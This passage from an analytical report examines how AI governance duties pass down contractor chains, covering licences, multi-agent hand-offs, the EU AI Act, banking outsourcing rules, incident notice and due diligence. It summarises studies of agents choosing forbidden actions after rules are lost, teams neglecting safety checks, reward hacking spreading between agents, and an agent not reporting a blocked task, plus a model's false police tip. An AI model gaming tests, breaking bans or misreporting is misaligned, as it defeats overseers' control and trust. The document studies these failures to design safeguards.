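Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear it.

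Together, the two rulings appear to keep Claude out of the department's systems but leave contractors free to use it in unrelated work. Lawyers at Blank Rome still advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If the consultancy also had a defence client, it might need a second document-analysis agent built on a different model.

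### Licence terms that disappear

Both sides in the Anthropic dispute knew what the usage policy prohibited, but the terms attached to downloaded models are often lost before a dispute arises. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, to software projects on GitHub. They collected data on about 1.6 million models and selected 9,112 popular ones. They then searched GitHub for Python files that named these models and analysed the code to confirm that each program ran one, which left 136,375 projects.

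In 128,568 (35.5%) of 362,424 links between a model and an application, the application broke the model's licence by the researchers' rules. In most of these cases, an application with a permissive licence, which restricts almost nothing, used a model with a machine-learning licence, which often restricts how people may use the model. Only 0.4% of the applications that used models with machine-learning licences kept a licence of that kind.

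The 35.5% depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Under two older sets of compatibility rules, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the same links counted as violations. Jewitt and colleagues reply that these rules were written for ordinary software and don't cover restrictions on use, which is a good reason to prefer their own. But many programs contain only a model's name and download the model from its original page when they run, so the person running the program gets it with the licence still attached. The study therefore shows that projects rarely repeat the terms, but it doesn't show that users are free of them or have broken them.

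Derived models, which are made by altering an existing model, provide more direct evidence of loss because they often carry their own licence label. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that when models derived from Gemma-licensed ones had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use. The paper suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of enforcement.

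Suppose the translation firm downloads a model that someone has adapted for Polish and relabelled in this way. The firm sees no restrictions and promises the vendor that there are none. But the person who relabelled the model could not grant rights they did not have, so the original developer may still have a claim, if the law protects model weights. The missing terms would probably not affect the translation of grant letters, because use restrictions mostly concern uses such as weapons and harassment. They would matter if the consultancy had to certify that everyone in the chain complied with every model licence.

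### Instructions in layers

The agency's own ban can also get lost before it reaches the model. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, describe the prompts that shape a model's answer as a supply chain. The model developer's instructions take priority over those of the company that builds the application, which take priority over the user's. Each party generally sees only the text it wrote, so perhaps nobody knows all the instructions.

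If a consultant types "do not contact applicants" into a request, that instruction ranks below the vendor's system prompt. The system prompt might contain a sensible-looking line such as "obtain any missing information before scoring", which the vendor wrote for clients who want their agents to send emails.

Neumann and colleagues tested whether the position of information affects a model's output. They gave six commercial models descriptions of 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and asked the models to describe people and rank them for scarce resources. When the information was in the system prompt, all six models showed more bias in their descriptions, and their rankings could shift further from the baseline. The experiment didn't test whether models obey a ban, and models have changed a lot since. Still, the result is a reason for the consultancy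 to ask where the vendor has put the ban and to read the text around it.

### Hand-offs between agents

An instruction can also weaken when one agent summarises its work for another. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for cases where a rule still appears in the prompt or summary but no longer governs what the agents do.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how a hand-off note between AI agents treated a rule, and tested how this affected the next agent's action. The study covered 1,296 simulated office tasks with six model configurations. In each task, a first agent correctly noticed that an action required something else first, such as a security review before sharing a document. A hand-off note was then written, and another agent read it and chose an action.

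| Treatment of the rule in the note | Rule weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened in a format designed to preserve it | 27.8% | 0% |
| Replaced by an earlier approval as precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded by repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
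| Summarised over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

These figures don't predict how often real chains fail. The researchers deliberately produced each kind of note, and the baseline rules allowed the last agent to proceed despite a mere caveat. A note that changed "must" to "should ideally" had therefore come close to permitting the action. The first row of the table is more useful to a customer, because it shows that the agents obeyed the rule every time they received it directly.

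The repairs were also simple. Sun and colleagues took 64 damaged notes and added four facts to each: that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can approve it, and what to do instead. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. When they left out only the statement that the action must stop, 7% of agents still chose the forbidden action. Leaving out any one of the other three led to no forbidden actions.

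A prompt telling the last agent to check for authorisation also cut forbidden actions to 1.6%. But the note remained damaged, so the next agent to receive it would need the same prompt. If the document-analysis agent behaves well only because of a check in the vendor's software, the translation firm does not benefit from that check.

A rule can also disappear within a single agent when software shortens its long history to save space. *The Missing Boundary (2026)* describes an agent told to prepare a plan for undoing a software release but not to carry it out. Runs of the same task began with identical steps and diverged only after the information about the ban was gone.

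Information also gets lost when agents report back. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), one agent asked another to look up economic data on the World Bank's website. The second agent could not open a page because the site's policy barred automated visitors, but it did not report this, so the first agent kept sending requests that were blocked for the same reason. A provider's restrictions could cause a similar problem in the grant chain. If the translation model refused to translate a page and its agent returned only a blank, the document-analysis agent might treat the application as incomplete.

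### Why teams of agents neglect a shared rule

Even when every agent has been given a rule, each may leave it to the others to follow. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that across 12 tasks, teams of agents served business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less well. Sub-agents focused on their own problems and dropped the constraints that applied to the whole task.

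Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents built software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers instructed the agents to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

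With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A customer therefore can't predict how a team will behave on one task from its results on another, or from tests of a single agent.

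The transcripts suggested diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix it when they found that it would harm patients. Differences in testing the software, discovering the harm and trying to fix it accounted statistically for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task. The explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

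#### What a published safety document achieved

The researchers also had the manager write a safety specification and share it with all the coders. The abstract lists this among the effective remedies, but the detailed results are more modest. On average, the document alone raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 15 percentage points over an unaided team. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised it by 26 points, and combining the two measures raised it by 32. The document seems to have made agents more cautious within their own parts of the work, but it didn't make them test more or discover more harm.

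This is awkward for a chain of companies. One firm can easily send another a document, but the translation firm is unlikely to let the vendor's safety agent change its files. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only teams that shared a model, a workspace and an operator. The agents in the grant chain share much less, so a safety lead would probably be harder to set up, and some agents might receive only a document.

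A ban on contact may suffer less from diffusion of responsibility than a duty to check the finished work. Each agent only has to refrain from contact, which it can do without knowing what the others are doing. The danger is that one agent breaks the ban and the others notice but do nothing.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents may also copy the violation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. The experiments used 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no honest solution could pass. They were instructed not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

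When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the team's shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated. In networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did when the record marked it as accepted.

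Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems. Results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An agency that knew which models a vendor used could learn something about this risk, though models may rank differently on other kinds of test.

Vaid did not test agents from different companies either. The cheating spread mainly because agents could see one another's work. Two translation firms normally can't see each other's work, so a company boundary may slow the spread. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, which fits this idea. That kind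 of hand-off can lose a rule, and it also seems to lose much of the bad example.

The risk is greater inside the vendor's own system. Suppose one agent emails an applicant to get a missing budget figure, the completed file passes an automatic check, and the vendor stores it as an example for other agents. Those agents then have an approved example of a forbidden method. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. For the grant files, the equivalent would be checking the source of each new figure before accepting the file.

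### Testing the ban on contacting applicants

The ban is easy to pass down as a contract term, but the instruction needs more care. Using the fixes that worked for Sun and colleagues, the vendor could write: "Never send anything to an applicant. If information is missing, mark the file incomplete and return it. Only the agency's grants officer can allow an exception." The vendor's software should attach this text unchanged to every task instead of letting an agent summarise it.

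The parties also have to agree on what counts as contact. Sending an email or filling in the form on an applicant's website counts. Opening the website is less clear. It should probably be allowed, but a link in an application could notify the applicant when someone opens it.

Removing the means of contact is the stronger protection. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing permissions at each delegation, so that an agent receives only the access its task requires. The document-analysis agent needs to read files and write scores, but it does not need an email account or web forms. Without that access, the ban on contact can hold even when a bad summary has omitted it.

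Access keys can carry such limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes keys that an agent can restrict further before passing them on, for instance to one task, one service or one hour. Without such limits, a sub-agent may call a tool with a key that identifies the software but not the user behind it. The vendor's email service would then receive a valid request from the vendor's own system, with no sign that it came from a job where contact is forbidden. The service should therefore check each message against the job's current permissions rather than accept another agent's request as proof of permission.

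These controls apply only within the company that sets them. The vendor can deny the translation agent access to the vendor's email service, but the translation firm may have its own. The vendor can reduce this risk by removing addresses and telephone numbers, which aren't needed for translation, from each page before sending it. An agent with web access may still be able to find an address from the applicant's name, so the translation firm should also promise to run the task without web or email access.

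Evidence of a breach is easier to get than with secret storage, because the email's recipient knows about it. But applicants may assume the message is genuine and answer it. The agency can make them more likely to report it by stating in the call for applications that all its messages come from one address.

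## Duties of oversight: review, audit and notice of incidents

Removing an agent's email account can enforce the ban on contacting applicants, but human review depends on people, because no setting can make a consultant read a letter before approving a refusal. The agency's three requirements leave out two other kinds of oversight that also depend on people: a right to inspect how firms do the work, and prompt notice when something goes wrong.

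A firm that sees only isolated pages can't take on the review, so that duty stays with the consultancy, or with the agency if the agency's own officials sign the refusals. Firms further down the chain can have only supporting duties, such as marking words that the translation model translated with low confidence.

Audit rights are easier to pass on, since any firm can agree to be inspected, but someone still has to arrange the inspection. Every contract can also include a duty of notice, though it has no effect until someone discovers the failure.

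### How the EU AI Act divides oversight

Under the EU's AI Act, the agent vendor in the grant chain is a "provider" because it develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. The consultancy is a "deployer" because it uses the system in its work. Their main oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include those that decide, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential public assistance. These duties would therefore apply to the grant chain if the agency paid hardship grants to individuals, but probably not if it funded festivals. Suppose it pays hardship grants.

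| Role under the Act | Firm in the grant chain | Main oversight duty |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Agent vendor | Build a system that people can understand, override and stop |
| Deployer | Consultancy, and perhaps the agency | Assign competent reviewers, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents |
| Supplier of a component | Cloud platform, translation firm | Agree in writing what information, access and help the provider will get |

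The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text on human oversight, also requires the vendor's system to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the consultancy to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the consultancy has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the regulator.

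This division mostly follows what each firm knows, but it leaves a gap between their duties. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Workload is one example of context. The vendor can display a warning on every file, but it cannot stop the consultancy from giving one reviewer 300 files a day.

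#### A new purpose can change the roles

The vendor sold the agent for general document analysis, not for deciding on benefits. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The consultancy could become the agent's provider just by using it on hardship grants.

The vendor must then cooperate. Since July 2026 the text has specified that this includes, where relevant, providing technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A line to that effect in the vendor's standard terms could leave the consultancy with a provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the information needed to perform them.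 The consultancy should check for such a line before it signs with the agency.

#### The written agreement with suppliers

If the vendor is the provider, Article 25(4) requires it and its component suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Unlike a customer's flow-down clause, this duty binds the supplier by law as well as by contract. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of covered components. They also made breaches of the cooperation duties punishable, according to the amending text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fines for these breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a large company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

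The agreement helps the vendor comply with the Act, but it doesn't pass on the agency's own rules, such as the ban on storage. The required content is also vague. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, worries that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk providers if they find the duty uncertain or excessive. A small translation firm might plausibly do this, but a large cloud platform with hundreds of such customers has more reason to write one standard agreement for all of them. The EU's AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms.

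Agents make the written agreement harder to obtain. Schnurr notes that a provider may have a contract with a cloud platform but none with the developer of a model hosted there. A web service may not know that a high-risk system is using it, because the connection is made only at runtime. If the document-analysis agent checks an address with a search engine, the vendor will struggle to get a written agreement from the search company. Limiting the agent to services that have already signed would help, as it does with sub-processors.

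Article 25(4) exempts third parties that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Being free of charge is not enough, so the search engine probably doesn't qualify. Whether the translation firm's open-weight model is exempt depends on its type and licence. A specialised translation model under an open-source licence probably is, but a general-purpose model is not, even if its developer doesn't know about the vendor. A licence that forbids certain uses may not count as free and open-source.

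Missing information eventually affects the reviewer. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with software and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to examine a recruitment system in which another company's model reads CVs, scores applicants and helps draw up a shortlist, while a person makes the final choice. They turned the Act's requirements into questions for the system's provider and examined which answers depended on the model's developer. They argue that gaps in those answers can make it hard for the employer to oversee the system. They did not test actual reviewers, but in the grant chain, a consultant can't allow for the translation model's weakness in Polish legal phrases if nobody has disclosed it.

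#### Model clauses for public buyers

At the top of the chain, public buyers can use the EU model contractual clauses for AI, a voluntary text by a network of procurement specialists. The March 2025 version has a full set of clauses for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. Under the full set, the supplier promises the buyer that it will meet the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight. The full set also provides for audits, but leaves matters such as payment and liability to the main contract.

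The clauses suit an agency that buys an AI system. The grant agency buys assessments, so it would have to adapt the clauses to cover the consultancy's use of AI. The consultancy would then need matching promises from the vendor.

#### When the duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that standards and national regulators were not ready. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which would include the grant agent, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

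The rules generally do not apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date until their design changes significantly. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A vendor that sells its agent only to consultancies might argue that this deadline does not apply to it. An agency that signs a two-year contract in January 2027 could therefore get little help from the Act before the contract ends, and should write the oversight duties it wants into the contract.

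### Banks as a test of oversight through several tiers

Banks also depend on long chains of technology suppliers, and regulators back their demands on those suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) keeps a bank fully responsible for its legal obligations even when a supplier runs the bank's systems. For critical or important functions, the contract must let the bank and its regulators inspect the supplier.

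The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) later added more detailed rules on subcontracting. They entered into force on 22 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532 supplementing DORA* (2025). Before letting a supplier subcontract part of a payment system, for example, a bank must assess whether the supplier can identify, vet and monitor its subcontractors. The contract must state which services the supplier may subcontract and on what conditions. Subcontractors must grant the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the supplier does. The supplier must tell the bank in advance about material changes to its subcontracting, and the bank can end the contract if the supplier makes them despite the bank's objection.

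The European supervisory authorities, which drafted these rules, had wanted to go further. Article 5 of the draft they submitted in July 2024 covered the bank's own monitoring of the subcontracting chain. The Commission rejected the draft because of that article. It wrote that the subject was "not within the scope of the mandate" in Article 30(5) of DORA, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission Rejects the RTS on Subcontracting under DORA* (2025). Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Commission considered the monitoring requirements not specifically linked to the conditions for subcontracting, which the mandate covered. The authorities acknowledged this assessment in March 2025, and the final regulation omits the monitoring duty. Its Article 5 covers material changes instead.

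The Commission removed the duty because the authorities had no power to create it, so the removal does not show that monitoring a whole chain is impossible or useless. The removal may also have changed less than it seems, since Jones Day's *Uniform Standards for ICT Subcontracting in EU Financial Sector* (2025) still describes enhanced oversight of "the entire subcontractor chain". The bank has to assess the chain and the supplier has to monitor it, but the bank has no separate duty under this regulation to monitor every tier itself.

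The final version is also more realistic for the grant agency, which would not need its own specialist to monitor a translation server. The agency would check that the consultancy supervises the vendor and that the vendor supervises the translation firm, and it would keep a right to inspect any of them.

A grant agency would find it harder than a bank does to get the suppliers to agree. Reed and colleagues describe how UK financial firms must secure access to an outsourcing supplier's data and premises for themselves, their auditors and the regulator. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial customers. A government buying for all its agencies might get similar terms, but a single grant agency probably would not.

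British regulators can also oversee some suppliers directly, rather than through the chain. The Treasury may designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The supplier must then carry out annual self-assessments, scenario tests and incident exercises for the regulators. Reed and colleagues expect the main AI model companies to become candidates for designation. But the regime is designed to protect the financial system, so it would not help with an error such as a mistranslated grant letter.

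#### Inspecting and stopping an agent

An auditor at the translation firm can probably find out in an afternoon whether the server stores text. Finding out why the model wrote "refused" is much harder, because a model's explanation of its own reasoning may be plausible but false. Reed and colleagues therefore want reviewers to have live access to logs and test results, clear ways to report problems, and possibly the authority to suspend the system.

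Some contracts for agents already include such powers. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes "kill-switch" rights, which let a customer suspend an agent immediately even if the vendor disagrees. It also describes a "shadow mode", in which the agent runs alongside the normal process without influencing decisions. The grant agency could ask for a shadow run on 500 old applications whose correct outcomes it knows.

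A right to suspend work is easier to enforce down a chain of delegation than a right to inspect it. Inspecting the translation firm requires its cooperation, but the vendor can stop sending it pages without asking anyone. If the agency can order the consultancy to stop, and the consultancy can order the vendor to stop, the agency can keep new files from reaching the firms below, though this does not address the files those firms already hold.

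### Seventy-two hours, three times over

Suppose the translation firm discovers at noon on a Monday that it has been storing applicants' letters. Its contract gives it 72 hours from learning of a breach to tell the vendor. The vendor then has 72 hours to tell the consultancy, and the consultancy has 72 hours to tell the agency. If each firm uses its full period, the agency hears after

3 × 72 = 216 hours,

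or nine days, on the Wednesday of the following week. Nobody has missed a deadline. Each further tier would add three days.

Cutting every period to 24 hours would reduce the total to three days. A better solution is for the translation firm to notify the agency and the vendor at the same time, as defence subcontractors notify the Pentagon. The agency then hears within 72 hours, however long the chain is. The vendor may not want to reveal its clients, but an incident address attached to each task would be enough for the translation firm to reach the agency.

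The law doesn't reliably provide this shortcut. The GDPR requires a processor to tell the controller about a personal data breach "without undue delay", but sets no deadline in hours. Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the regulator, but doesn't require it to inform its customer.

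All these periods start only when somebody learns of the failure. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic had both developed and run the model, so a chain of contractors doesn't explain the delay. The police had received the tip, but it had been marked as spam. An applicant could just as easily delete a strange email from the document-analysis agent.

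If a failure in the grant chain took 60 days to discover and another nine to report to the agency, the agency would learn of it after 69 days. Cutting each notice period to 24 hours would save six days, while discovering the failure within a week would save 53. The agency should therefore negotiate harder over detection than over notice, for instance by requiring the vendor to check its agents' outgoing messages against a list of permitted recipients every week.

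A notice deadline that starts when a firm learns of an incident also gives the firm a reason not to look for incidents. Reed and colleagues observe that minimal monitoring lets a firm plausibly claim ignorance and avoid the evidence against it that rigorous monitoring would produce. GSA's seven-day notice of model changes has the same weakness. A contract could start the period when the firm should have known, but the parties would then argue about what it should have known. A required weekly check is easier to enforce because it is easier to tell whether the firm did it.

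### The case for a named reviewer

The agency could require every refusal to name the person who reviewed it. An applicant who objects would then have someone to question, and that person could not simply blame the software. This fits Bovens's definition of accountability, provided the reviewer can explain the decision and may face consequences for it. A reviewer may also know things the agent doesn't, for example that late documents are normal because a flood closed the local tax office.

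Some experimental evidence supports this hope. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone. A consultant who reads Polish and knows the grant rules might be in that position.

Across all the experiments, however, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks, and approving a refusal is such a task. If the agent is more accurate than the consultant, the consultant may overrule it when it is right.

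#### When review becomes a rubber stamp

Critics of review point out that a signature proves someone approved the refusal, but not that anyone considered it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, shows how strongly AI suggestions can sway professionals. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right about 45% of the time and the inexperienced ones about 20%.

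Checking grant files differs from reading mammograms, and may be easier for a consultant who has the original letter. But a consultant may have only the English translation, while the radiologists were judging images in their own field. Errors may also be rarer in real work than in an experiment, and people generally miss rare errors more often.

Better AI may make reviewers less likely to notice its failures, because people trust an accurate system more. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the accuracy-trust paradox and concludes that more capable systems will be harder to supervise. Even if that is true, the results may not get worse. Suppose the agent wrongly recommends 100 refusals and reviewers catch 45 of them, leaving 55 applicants wrongly refused. If a better agent made only 20 such mistakes and its more trusting reviewers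 caught two, 18 applicants would be wrongly refused. But the reviewers would be catching only 10% of the mistakes instead of 45%, and their signatures would not show the decline.

A signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone blamed this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A junior consultant who has two minutes per file did not set the workload, choose the agent or agree the price. Reviewing 2,000 recommended refusals takes about 67 hours at that speed and 500 hours at 15 minutes each, and under a fixed-price contract the consultancy pays for the extra hours.

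The organisation can be responsible even if no individual reviewer is. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. It argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. As Reed and colleagues recount, the data protection regulator rejected this defence because an organisation that uses such a system is responsible for its output. Holding the consultancy to account therefore does not require a named reviewer, and naming one does not replace naming someone with real control. UK financial regulation makes certain senior managers personally responsible, and the agency could similarly ask for the name of the partner who sets the reviewers' workload.

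#### Making the review measurable

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". To find out how much its own review achieves, the agency could have the consultancy plant 50 deliberately wrong refusals among the real ones, count how many the reviewers reverse, and remove the planted files before any decision goes out. If reviewers caught 20, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. The agency would learn far more from this rough estimate than from 2,000 signatures.

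The design of the review screen also affects oversight. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions about images. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. If a consultant can approve a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to reverse it, the consultancy is encouraging approval. Asking for a sentence of reasons in both cases would remove that difference.

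The agency might also require a second reviewer, which the AI Act requires only for certain biometric identifications. If each reviewer independently missed 55% of the errors, about 30% would get past both. But two consultants who read the same English translation are not independent, since one mistranslation would mislead both. A second reviewer who reads the Polish original would be much more useful.

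## Supply-chain due diligence as a template

Suppose the translation firm stores applicants' letters, and its contract with the vendor doesn't ban storage. Flow-down has failed at that link, and the agency can only complain to the consultancy about the missing term. Supply-chain due diligence would instead place a continuing duty on the consultancy, as the company at the top of the chain. It would have to look for such harm throughout the chain, including at firms it has no contract with, deal with the worst of it, and report what it did.

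Supply-chain due diligence is mostly a duty of effort. If the consultancy asks sensible questions, discovers the storage and presses the vendor to end it, it may have done its duty even if the vendor refuses. By contrast, a supplier that promises to delete a letter but keeps it has broken that promise, however hard it tried. The final GSA clause combines the two approaches by requiring contractors to use best efforts in vetting subcontractors and to copy clauses into their subcontracts.

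A flow-down clause also applies equally to every subcontract that meets its trigger, whereas due diligence lets a company set priorities. A company with 2,000 suppliers can't investigate all of them, so it ranks possible harms by severity and likelihood and starts with the worst.

### The OECD's six steps

The OECD applied this approach to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026. The guidance is voluntary, but governments have committed to promoting the guidelines behind it. Anyone can bring a case against a company to a National Contact Point, which offers mediation. The contact point must publish a final statement and may make recommendations, but it can't order a company to pay.

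The guidance sorts companies into three groups by what they do. Group 1 supplies inputs such as data, code, computing power and money. Group 2 designs, develops, deploys or operates AI systems, and Group 3 uses them in its own work. The consultancy belongs to Group 3, while the vendor, the translation firm and the developers of both models belong to Group 2. The cloud platform is in Group 1 when it rents out servers and in Group 2 when it runs the general model for customers. Such overlaps were awkward in GSA's June draft, where each role had its own clause. They matter less here because all the groups follow the same six steps.

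| Step | What the consultancy could do |
|---|---|
| 1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management | Put a partner in charge, and allow no AI tool to read applicants' letters before someone has checked it |
| 2. Identify and assess harm | List its AI tools, mark the document-analysis agent as high-risk, and ask the vendor who else receives the pages |
| 3. Stop, prevent or reduce harm | Have the vendor switch off storage at the translation firm or stop using the firm |
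| 4. Track the results | Check again after a few months and whenever a model or supplier changes |
| 5. Communicate | Tell the agency, and where appropriate the public, what it found and did |
| 6. Provide or support a remedy | Help the agency reopen applications that it wrongly refused |

The steps run at the same time and repeat. The last step goes beyond what most AI rules require. The OECD argues that other frameworks deal less thoroughly with remedies and with consulting the people affected. The contracts in the grant chain support this, since they mostly cover what firms owe each other.

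#### What the ranking leaves for later

A company judges the severity of a harm by how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. A letter that enters a training set is very hard to remove, so that risk would rank high even if it is unlikely. Mistranslated refusals are probably more common, but the agency can reopen an application once somebody notices the mistake. An unwanted email asking for a budget figure would come last, since it does the applicant little harm.

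However, the agency did not rank its requirements. It banned all contact with applicants, perhaps because one helpful email could let the other applicants challenge the whole competition as unfair. A consultancy could follow the guidance faithfully and still deal with this problem last. A customer that wants every rule kept still needs a contract term for each.

#### Causing, contributing and being linked

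What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. If the translation firm keeps letters without permission, it causes the harm and should stop and remedy it. The vendor contributes if it substantially helped or encouraged the firm, for instance by choosing a cheaper plan under which the firm stores text. It should then end its own contribution, remedy its share and press the firm to address the rest of the harm. The consultancy is probably only "directly linked" to the storage, through the service it sells. It should use whatever influence, or "leverage", it has over the other firms, but under the guidance it need not compensate the applicants.

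This position can change. In one of the guidance's examples, a company develops a system to detect skin cancer and buys its training images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from labelling them. At first the company is only linked to the harm, but it may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying the images and does nothing. By the same reasoning, a consultancy that learns of the storage in March and is still sending letters in June is probably no longer only linked to the harm.

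In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, credits the guidance with practical steps but complains that it "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". The OECD deliberately left out a catalogue of risks so that the text would not become outdated. The guidance does list uses that other frameworks treat as high-risk, including decisions on access to essential public services. A consultancy working on hardship grants would therefore know to look closely for risks, but would get less help identifying them.

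### The EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, will require the largest companies in Europe to look for harm to human rights and the environment. They will have to examine their own operations, their subsidiaries and the business partners in their "chain of activities". The EU cut the directive back in February 2026, before it had applied to any company. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026), a law firm's account of the changes, estimates that they reduced the number of companies covered by up to about 70%.

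| | Before the 2026 amendments | Now |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover worldwide | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover worldwide |
| Non-EU companies | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Civil liability | An EU-wide rule | Left to each country's law |
| Last resort with a supplier | End the relationship | Suspend it, if the law governing the contract allows this |
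| Upper limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |

Lower thresholds also apply to some franchising groups. EU countries have until 26 July 2028 to write the rules into national law, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029.

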